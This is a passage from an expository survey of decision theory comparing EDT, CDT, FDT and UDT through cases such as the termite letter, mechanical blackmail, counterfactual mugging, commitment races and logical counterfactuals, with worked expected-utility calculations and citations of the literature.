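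- There are no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she would refuse to pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. What happens under each policy is as follows:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

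A policy of paying therefore costs $1,000 whenever there are no termites and saves nothing when there are. If the chance of termites is 10% under either policy, an agent who would pay has an expected loss of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900, while an agent who would refuse has an expected loss of $100,000.

A follower of EDT pays anyway. Given that she has received the letter, paying means there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, even though it has no effect on whether the house has termites. Anyone who can predict her can make money by sending her such letters. If she had chosen a policy before the letter came, as an updateless form of EDT requires, she would have refused.

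In Soares and Fallenstein's original case, an AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends it a similar message asking for $100 million. An AI that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, compared with only $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that neither the tickle defence nor ratification can help EDT here, because the agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she will pay, but this is doubtful. Once the letter has arrived, her payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem with $1,001,000 subtracted from each. Paying corresponds to taking one box, refusing corresponds to taking both, and a house without termites corresponds to a full box. If she has decided to pay, she can infer that there are no termites, so she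 would be $1,000 better off keeping her money. Paying therefore seems to fail the ratification test, as one-boxing does. The case is still a problem for ordinary EDT, which recommends both one-boxing and paying.

FDT recommends taking one box but refusing to pay, because the contents of the opaque box depend on a forecast of the agent's decision and the termites don't. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying can't change whether the letter arrived or whether the house has termites, and would just lose her $1,000. Under FDT, a different output could change whether she receives the letter, but not whether she has termites.

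Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking an agent who has termites and a letter what would have happened if she had paid. A CDT agent says that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that the infallible predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent says that she would have had termites and no letter.

Levinstein and Soares give their FDT agent an argument that sounds more like CDT. She reasons that if there are termites, she would lose $1,001,000 by paying and only $1,000,000 by refusing. But an agent who would pay never gets the letter when she has termites, so FDT should not produce the $1,001,000 figure. They also argue, more convincingly, that paying would only change when the letter comes, which is no real improvement.

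### Mechanical blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, unlike in the termite letter problem, paying prevents the harm. A blackmailer has information that would cost both him and the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. He has written a program that will publish it unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he can't stop the program himself once it is running. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts that she would pay. She receives a message that the program is running.

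An agent who follows CDT or EDT compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he runs the program. An agent who follows FDT supposes that her decision procedure outputs "refuse" when she receives the message. If the blackmailer's predictions are perfect, he would then not have run the program and she would have lost nothing, so she refuses.

Now suppose that he sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that he wrongly expects an agent who would refuse to pay, and suppose that he always recognizes an agent who would pay. The expected losses are:

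Output "pay": $1,000

Output "refuse": e × $1,000,000

These are equal when *e* is 0.001, or 0.1%. If the error rate is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. If it is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second rate as 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110, so the agent should still refuse.)

In general, FDT recommends refusing if *e* is less than the sum demanded divided by the harm threatened. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a researcher demands $100 million from an AI to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost it $150 million. The AI should refuse unless the researcher would wrongly threaten more than two thirds of the AIs that refuse. But if a blackmailer demands $1 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if he would threaten fewer than one in a million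 of those who refuse. FDT is therefore poor protection against small demands from blackmailers who often threaten people who would refuse.

The protection is imperfect, because with an error rate of 0.09%, a few agents who refuse will receive the message anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that under FDT these agents should still refuse, even though they know that the blackmailer has misjudged them and that refusing will cost them $1,000,000.

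In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. If she is so proud that she would rather ruin herself and the blackmailer than give in, she will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Her pride would also make her refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone indiscriminately, whereas an FDT agent would pay him.

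### The argument from precommitment

Given advance notice, followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box when the boxes are transparent, and not to pay the mechanical blackmailer. A follower of CDT would also bind herself to take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money, but a follower of FDT gets the same benefit without having to bind herself.

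A defender of CDT can accept that it is rational to bind oneself in advance to taking only the full box, but deny that an agent who never did so should take only that box once she sees it is full. She would give up $1,000 and gain nothing. Simon Burgess and James Joyce both accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself to an act that she would later have no reason to perform.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses, and that CDT tells its followers to stop using CDT before they meet a predictor. This is awkward for CDT, but it won't seem decisive to someone who thinks a theory can be correct about acts without being a good theory to follow. MacAskill allows for this view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by distinguishing the standard for judging an act from the procedure for choosing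 one. Checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. In the same way, refusing blackmail could be a good rule to have and still be the wrong act when a threat arrives. Schwarz also holds that an agent sometimes shouldn't follow a plan even though it maximizes expected utility and she is sure she will follow it.

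Soares and Fallenstein show that CDT agents cannot always solve the problem by binding themselves. In their "retro blackmail" case, the researcher with the virus obtains an AI's original source code. The AI then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher can work out from the original code whether the AI will take that chance.

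An AI that follows CDT thinks that rewriting itself so that it can't pay would not affect the researcher's prediction, because the researcher's copy of its code is causally separate from it. If it is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it expects to lose $100 million if it stays able to pay and $150 million if it doesn't. It would therefore give up almost $50 million to avoid the rewrite, even though the rewrite would have protected it. An agent that treats the copy as reaching the same decision it does would rewrite itself, and the researcher would foresee this and not release the virus. Choosing a policy in advance therefore isn't enough for an agent that still judges policies only by their causal effects.

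### The value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay not to see inside the transparent boxes. This conflicts with the common assumption in economics that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off, since she can always ignore it. Suppose the predictor can foresee whether the EDT follower will wear a blindfold. If she wears one, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees and so expects only $11,000, which makes the blindfold worth up to $979,000 to her.

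A follower of FDT takes one box in the ordinary problem too, for an expected $990,000, but she does slightly better if she can see inside the box first. The predictor wrongly leaves it empty 1% of the time, and when she sees that it is empty, she can take the $1,000. This adds $10 on average, so she would not pay for a blindfold.

This argument is weaker against CDT. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a follower of CDT would not pay for a blindfold either, because she would take both boxes with or without it.

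The principle is also open to dispute. I. J. Good offered a proof in 1967 that an informed decision is always expected to be at least as good as an uninformed one, but Schwarz calls this "clearly false" and has discussed counterexamples. Knowing the combination to a safe, for instance, may be a disadvantage if a thief can tell that you know it. A follower of EDT might compare the boxes to the safe, since her trouble also comes from how someone else responds to what she will know. But the predictor responds only to what she would do with the knowledge, not to the knowledge itself as the thief does, so she could look and lose nothing if she were still willing to take one box.

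### Ignoring what the agent can see

To many philosophers, this sounds like advice to ignore the facts. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

Schwarz rules out some easy justifications for refusing. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who would refuse can still be blackmailed. The victim is also certain she will never face anything like it again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept.

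Schwarz also objects to how FDT reaches its advice. In mechanical blackmail with a perfect predictor, the value of refusing comes entirely from scenarios in which the agent receives no threat and so never refuses anything. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if an FDT agent considers what would happen if she performed an act. Schwarz points out that this can't be right, since supposing that she refuses rules out the scenarios in which she doesn't. He says they should instead describe her as supposing that her decision function gives a certain output, whether or not she ever acts on it. This seems correct and fits their own formula, but FDT then needs another explanation of why that supposition should guide someone who has already received the message.

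MacAskill turns the complaint into a principle that he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each option would give her should choose the option that gives her the most. FDT violates this principle in the transparent boxes problem and, more shockingly, in his Bomb case, where it recommends taking a box that the agent can see contains a live bomb. But paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the principle, so anyone who thinks a selfish traveller should pay after reaching the city must reject it as MacAskill states it.

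Yudkowsky and Soares deny that FDT ignores evidence. An agent who has received a blackmail message sets a different node from an agent who hasn't, so the two may act differently. But the agent who has received the message can still suppose that she would have seen something else if her output had been different. This answers the charge that her observations make no difference to her, but not Schwarz's objection that once she has seen the message, she should stop giving weight to possibilities in which it never came.

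MIRI published another reply, titled "Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". A reader of Schwarz's post quotes Soares as saying that all decision-making power "comes from the ability to induce contradictions". If a program ranks its options and takes the best one, it would be contradictory for it to take a worse one. Likewise, if a blackmailer predicts perfectly, it would be contradictory for an agent whose decision function returns "refuse" to receive the threat. The scenario in which she refuses and suffers for it can't occur, so it shouldn't count against refusing.

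When predictors make mistakes, that scenario is rare rather than impossible. The same reader argued that FDT still does better, because its followers end up in bad situations less often. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare how well agents do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, and by that test followers of CDT usually do better. The LessWrong essay *coherent care* argues against CDT and EDT as "naively updateful" theories but leaves room for some forms of updating.

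Some defenders of refusing say that the agent can't be sure the threat is real. Soares and Fallenstein write that, in a sense, she acts as if she can't tell whether she is observing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. Another reader of Schwarz's post passed on the argument that the person in the story may be only a hypothetical version of the agent. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

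If the predictor runs a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, the agent may be unsure whether she is the real agent or the simulation. CDT would then also give her some reason to refuse, because a simulated refusal could cause the blackmailer to leave the real agent alone. But a driver who studies a traveller's face is not simulating her arrival in the city, and FDT still tells the traveller to pay him. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent also refuses the blackmailer even when she knows that he has predicted wrongly, so her reason for refusing can't be that she might exist only in his prediction.

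## Choosing a whole policy: Dai's updateless theory

The traveller who pays her driver is alive because she is someone who would pay. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gets nothing for her money because a coin has already landed the wrong way. An agent following Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) pays anyway, because she evaluates each output using her initial probabilities and never revises them based on what she sees.

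### The algorithm of 2009

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an AI that cares about a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, each of which might be the universe. The AI's utility function rates combinations of execution histories, one for each program. An execution history is a complete record of what a program does when it runs. When the AI receives an input, it uses its "mathematical intuition" to estimate how all the programs would run if it returned a given output.

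McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning output Y on input X as:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a combination of histories, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. The AI calculates this sum for every possible output and returns the output with the highest total. McAllister points out that the intuition doesn't have to involve reading the programs' source code, as long as it can supply these probabilities.

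When what the AI wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, its preferences reduce to a utility function for each program and a set of weights, which serve as its prior probabilities. Dai treated parts of the design as provisional. He used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics until someone could find the right method, and, for simplicity, he described a brute-force search. He also suggested that the list of programs should by default cover all of mathematics, since we can't rule out Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists.

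Dai's AI doesn't change its weights when it makes an observation, whereas an ordinary Bayesian sets the probability of every excluded possibility to zero and scales up the rest. If a program never calls the AI with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on its output for X, the program will run identically whatever the AI returns for X. It therefore adds the same amount to every total, and the AI can ignore it.

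cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, describes the same rule in terms of copies. The agent finds all the copies of itself, in every universe, that face the same decision with the same information, and it chooses for all of them at once. If it wakes up without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, it acts as if it were both.

### Predictions from an urn

Dai used the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones to show that his algorithm can behave like a Bayesian without updating. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and its goal is to maximise its average score.

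Ten balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders, which all have the same weight. Let *q* be the AI's output when it has seen a single red ball. In half of the orders the first ball is white, so the AI never receives this input and *q* makes no difference. In the other 1,814,400 orders, the second ball is red 806,400 times and white 1,008,000 times. The total score for the second prediction in these orders is:

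806,400 × log q + 1,008,000 × log(1 − q)

This is highest when *q* is 806,400 ÷ 1,814,400, or 4/9. A Bayesian would also say 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. In Dai's sample run, the first four predictions are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7, each of which is the proportion of red balls left in the urn.

The match depends on the AI's output for one observation having no effect where it observes something else. A predictor can break that condition.

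### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) used smaller sums than Yudkowsky's later version. The predictor asks for $100 after one result of the toss and, after the other, gives $10,000 to an agent he predicts would have paid. Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent learns about the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract forcing her to pay. She will never meet the predictor again. The coin is deterministic, so it landed the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, even if quantum mechanics implies that many exist.

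Dai wrote the problem as a short program that runs once for heads and once for tails, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The AI starts with $100, and the predictor asks for it after heads. If the predictor is always right, the AI ends up with:

| | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Would refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI receives the input "heads". In the urn example, it could ignore the runs in which it would never receive its current input. Here it can't ignore the tails run, because the predictor's forecast in that run depends on what the AI would return for "heads". It therefore pays, and gains $4,950 more on average than if it refused.

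The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Let *d* be how much choosing to pay raises the probability that he forecasts payment. On average, paying earns the AI 0.5 × *d* × $10,000 and costs it 0.5 × $100, so it should pay whenever *d* is more than 0.01.

Many readers of Nesov's post thought this was absurd. One defender of paying asked them to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and the predictor had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." They would then wish they were people who paid. An objector replied that this was not the situation Nesov had described, and that once the coin had landed, handing over $100 could not make the $10,000 more likely.

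A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one who always refuses gains nothing. The objector can still say that the $100 she pays after heads buys her nothing, since the reward depends on what she would have done after tails. But he has to accept that agents who reason as he does will end up poorer than those who always pay, however the coin lands.

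### Why the other theories refuse

An agent who follows CDT or EDT conditions on the coin having landed heads. Only the "after heads" column of the table then matters to her, so she keeps her $100. She would have agreed to pay if asked to commit early enough. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent would prefer to commit to a different choice from the one she will later make. It argues that an AI with this trait has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky.

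What counts as early enough depends on the theory. Suppose the predictor works by scanning the agent's brain and running a simulation of her. Her answers are:

| When someone asks her to commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| After the scan, before she knows the result | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
| After she knows the result | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |

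After the scan, a follower of CDT thinks her decision can't affect the simulation, so agreeing would cost her $50 on average and gain her nothing. A follower of EDT still treats her decision as evidence of what the simulation will do, so agreeing is worth $4,950 to her until she learns how the coin landed. According to the page, such problems usually just assume this correlation, and both agents might pay even after heads if they thought they could be the simulation.

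People disagree about what timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that a follower of his theory would refuse to pay, because she takes the result of the toss into account before choosing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that the theory's answer "seems undefined". It also reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent who gets the offer repeatedly should pay to win the $10,000 in a later round, but notes that CDT seems to recommend that too.

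Yudkowsky also claimed that TDT gives a good answer in Parfit's hitchhiker, which seems to conflict with the claim that TDT fully conditions on observations. One way to reconcile the claims is to look at what the agent's output influences in the graph. The driver's decision depends on whether she would pay, so when she supposes a different output, she also has to recalculate whether she is in the city. The coin doesn't depend on her output, so it stays heads under every supposition. On this reading, TDT revises an observation only when it depends on the agent's choice, while UDT also gives weight to the possibility that the coin landed tails.

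A TDT agent who is certain that the coin landed heads gives no weight to anything that happens after tails, so she does not pay the mugger. Some people on LessWrong suggested that she would pay with the right graph. The graph would need an arrow from her output to the forecast that the predictor uses after tails, but this arrow would not change her decision while she gives tails no weight. She would pay only if her graph also included events that she cares about but knows are not real, and she would then effectively be following UDT.

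### Two copies that must choose differently

The 2009 algorithm doesn't always find the best policy. In February 2010 Dai described a game in which an experimenter makes two copies of an agent and shows one the number 1 and the other the number 2. Without communicating, each must answer A or B. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize their combined winnings.

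The copy that sees 1 tries to work out what would happen if it answered A. That depends on how the other copy responds to 2, and nothing in the problem favours either answer. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to answer A or B, its own options look equally good. It needs a rule to break the tie, such as choosing the first answer in alphabetical order. The other copy uses the same rule, so both answer A and get nothing.

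Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a mapping *f* is:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as described by E if the algorithm implemented *f*. In Dai's game there are four mappings:

| Answer to 1 | Answer to 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
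| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies make this calculation before considering their own number. Two mappings tie at $20, but the copies now apply their tie-breaking rule to whole mappings, so they choose the same one. If they choose the first in alphabetical order, the copy that sees 1 answers A, the copy that sees 2 answers B, and they get the $20.

The original algorithm could also win if its mathematical intuition assigned probability 1 to the other copy giving the opposite answer. But the designer would have to know the solution already and build it in. The intuition is supposed to be a general method for working out consequences, and nothing in this problem justifies that certainty.

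*Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which the original algorithm can fail to choose the plainly better option. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ. Let *p* be the probability that she would choose $20 in the other case. Choosing $20 is then worth $20 × *p* and choosing $10 is worth $10 × (1 − *p*). If *p* is below one third, the original algorithm chooses $10. UDT1.1 compares the policy of always choosing $20 with the policy of always choosing $10, so it always chooses $20.

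Soares and Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses a policy can always choose to act as though she had conditioned on her observations, but an agent who conditions can't always act as though she had chosen a policy. They note that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. The argument compares policies by their expected utility before the agent observes anything, so someone who thinks she should use her current beliefs can reject it.

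Choosing a policy also requires a list of everything the agent might observe, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of that list. Ten yes-or-no observations can turn out in 1,024 ways, so an agent with two possible acts has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies to compare. UDT1.01, a version from 2024, goes back to choosing individual acts and is meant for restricted kinds of environment in which the effect of one choice doesn't really depend on the others.

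### Which prior to use

UDT tells an agent to use her prior, but she has held many different beliefs over her life. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated the problem with a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first one, without asking for anything or offering a choice. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two predictors, and that it will be No-mega with probability *p*. A disposition to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × *p*, so she should be disposed to pay only if *p* is below about 33%.

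An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega because the first predictor is standing in front of her, since that would be updating. Another commenter put the difficulty as a dilemma. If the agent uses the beliefs she had before she met either predictor, it is unclear why they should guide her now. If she uses her beliefs after meeting the first predictor and seeing the coin, paying just loses her $100.

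Defenders of paying answer that she can expect to meet the first predictor much more often than No-mega watches her. That may be a reasonable guess, but it makes her decision depend on how common such beings are.

The usual calculation avoids the question by using the beliefs of someone who has heard the rules but not the result. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 comes from, and answers that the predictor told her he had tossed a fair coin. She learned at the same time that it had landed heads. The calculation therefore uses the coin's fairness but ignores the result, and UDT needs a principled reason for treating the two differently.

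For an AI, one candidate is the moment of its creation. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed that an AI should ask what its creator would have written for each input in an enormous lookup table, given enough time and computing power. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The creator didn't know how the coin would land, so she would have written "pay". This approach settles which prior to use, but it also binds the AI to its creator's mistakes and oversights.

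cousin_it began with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate. Nobody can compute this prior exactly. As a commenter pointed out, we give heads and tails equal weight only because we can't see which of the two has the higher prior, so we are already relying on a guess about the prior.

"Open-minded updatelessness", proposed in July 2023, relaxes the rule for agents who failed to consider some possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, she revises her prior and uses it to choose her policy again. Abram Demski defended an open-minded form of UDT in August 2024. This approach would help an AI whose creator had overlooked something, but the AI would need a way to tell new possibilities from ordinary evidence, which it is still supposed to set aside.

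### A digit of pi

By September 2009 people on LessWrong were discussing a version of counterfactual mugging that involves uncertainty about mathematics. In this version, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks for $100. If it is even, he pays $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid if it had been odd. The agent doesn't know the digit, so she gives each case a probability of 50%. As with the coin, being someone who pays seems to have an expected value of $4,950.

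Now suppose she calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. Her prior still includes a program in which a coin lands tails, but it includes none in which this digit of pi is even. Once she has worked this out, her mathematical intuition gives the even case a probability of zero, and paying is worth −$100. The same agent would therefore pay after seeing how the coin landed but might refuse after calculating the digit.

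Nesov's coin is deterministic, just as the digit of pi is, and the agent was just as ignorant of how it would land. This weakens one defence of treating the two cases differently, which is that the coin might have landed the other way but pi could not have been different. Someone who builds an AI without knowing the digit also has the same reason to make it pay as she would with a coin.

To be updateless about mathematics, the agent would have to choose her policy using what she believed at some early stage of her calculations. That stage would have to come before she knew the digit, but late enough for her to understand the game and tell what her policy would lead to. In a 2023 reply to cousin_it's post, Dai wrote that UDT1.1 is not updateless about logical facts, and that making it so without causing other trouble is an open problem.

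### An agent that can outcompute its predictor

The same weakness can make extra computing power a disadvantage. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than she does. She can simulate the predictor to learn its forecast, and taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever the forecast was. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can work out that she will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent who couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

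Vladimir Nesov argued in 2010 that this predictor is no different from a rock, because it predicts two-boxing whatever the agent decides. Dai disagreed in his 2023 reply. The predictor makes its prediction by reasoning about UDT1.1, and would presumably make a different one about an agent who ignored the result of her simulation.

A UDT agent does not ignore the simulation here, although she takes only one transparent box even when she can see that it is full. With the transparent boxes, she can suppose that a different output would have led to a different forecast, whereas here her mathematical intuition has already calculated the forecast and she treats it as fixed, like the digit of pi.

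A reader asked why the agent couldn't decide not to simulate the predictor. cousin_it replied that the versions of UDT available in 2010 had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". In Dai's design, the agent chooses only her final output, not how her mathematical intuition works, so if it simulates the predictor, she can't prevent it.

The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) shows that computing power is not the only thing that matters. In both of its models, the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search for as long as it needs. The other can consider only proofs up to a certain length but uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove Peano arithmetic sound.

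If the agent has the stronger axioms, she can prove that the predictor's conclusions about her will be correct, so she finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and takes one box. If they swap methods, she can work out whether the box is full but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. She takes both boxes whether it is full or empty, and the predictor proves that she will and leaves the box empty. A comment on the post suggests that taking both could be right, because the agent doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But it is still worrying that she fails because of how she searches for proofs.

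### Commitment races

The agent who can compute more than her predictor loses because she responds to its forecast instead of influencing it. When several agents can predict one another, each has a reason to settle on a policy first and leave the others to adapt, which is called a commitment race.

In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He then steals something small. Under CDT she should let it go, because revenge would now only harm her. Under UDT she should carry out the threat, provided people seldom steal from those who carry out such threats, since she will then rarely have to take revenge. But Bob can reason in the same way. If he becomes someone who steals no matter what Alice threatens, and she can foresee this, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. If neither foresees the other's policy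 in time, he steals and she beats him up.

cousin_it described a bargaining game with the same structure. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligent players can presumably agree on $5 each. But a human who faces a superintelligence can demand $9. It predicts her demand and does best by asking for $1. As Dai spelled out in 2023, she doesn't need to simulate her opponent. She just has to know that it will work out her decision and then respond in the way that is best for it.

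The superintelligence could protect itself by choosing its demand without considering its prediction of hers. If it settled on $5 and she could foresee this, she would do best by asking for $5 too. But ignoring the other player's demand helps only if the other player adjusts her demand in response. The superintelligence could also settle on $9, and if she has done the same, their demands add up to $18 and both get nothing.

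UDT1.1 solves coordination between copies of an agent because both copies have the same preferences and so rank the mappings in the same way. Suppose instead that two agents with different preferences each choose C or D. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. If they choose the same, both get nothing. Each prefers to be the one who chooses D, and UDT1.1 gives them no common ranking to settle which of them it will be. If both commit to D before finding out what the other will do, they get nothing.

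An agent who wants to win such a race has to commit early, when she knows least about the others, because they can commit first if she waits to learn more. Updating on what another agent will do helps her avoid a clash if that agent has already settled on a policy, but if the other agent knows she updates, it has a reason to demand $9. Martín Soto argued in a February 2024 post that updatelessness "doesn't solve most problems". Dai wrote in 2023 that two problems cousin_it had listed in 2010 were still open: the $9 demand and the general case of agents who know each other's source code.

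## Working out what a different output would have implied

An agent who follows FDT or UDT compares the outputs her algorithm might give, but a deterministic algorithm gives only one output for a given input. If hers returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" means supposing a contradiction. Logical counterfactuals are therefore a kind of counterpossible, a claim about what would follow from something impossible.

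In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a statement S is both true and false. Since S is true, "S or pigs can fly" is true. But S is also false, so pigs can fly. If the agent's algorithm in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" is also a contradiction. From it she can conclude that the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would be full. She needs a way to accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

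### What FDT takes as given

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would revise an agent's probabilities to fit any mathematical statement she supposes. With it, she could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so their final formula instead uses a graph supplied in advance.

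An agent therefore still has no way to find the graph for a situation nobody has described to her. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

The agent could try asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a Newcomb predictor has studied the function she actually uses, so for the prediction to change with her choice, she would have to suppose that her actual function behaved like the new one, which is the impossible supposition again. Schwarz suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory* that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That is possible, and a predictor who had studied such an agent would have expected her to take one box. It is less clear what this supposition implies about a twin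 in another room, who might no longer be her twin if she were a different kind of agent.

Schwarz's main complaint is that nobody has a good model of impossible suppositions. Mathematicians make them in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a larger one. But they accept whatever they can derive from the supposition, however absurd. If an FDT agent did the same, Schwarz says, she could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square.

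Schwarz also worries that supposing a false output would break the rule of probability that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. The agent would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem about expected utility covers FDT, but Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes suppositions never break such rules.

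He also asks what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another in a second, unrelated problem. When the agent imagines FDT giving different advice in this problem, should she assume its advice in the second stays the same? If not, FDT may recommend an act in this problem because of the benefits of acting differently in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer in their paper. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also reason about how someone's prediction of them would differ if they chose differently, and an FDT agent only needs to answer questions of that kind.

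Soares and Fallenstein give a better example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. That conclusion seems likely to remain reasonable even if someone proves that P and NP differ.

So people can make sense of some impossible suppositions, but these examples don't show how they do it. The twin prime case is also easier than the agent's. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so a mathematician can treat its falsity as a real possibility. An agent who has worked out what she will do can't treat her other options that way.

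### Drawing the graph

Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt extends Pearl's causal graphs. For a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, they draw a node for the program's algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate.

The first obstacle is building such a graph. A detailed enough description of the world would mention transistors or particles, not algorithms, so the agent would need a way to recognize her own algorithm in it. Her opponent might be running the same algorithm in another programming language, or in a deliberately obscure form.

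Even a reliable method of finding copies might not be enough. Suppose that the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite the rest of the time. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), the agent should reason:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

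She should cooperate. But to calculate these figures she needs a graph in which her opponent's act depends on both her algorithm and a source of randomness, and she won't get one by searching for exact copies.

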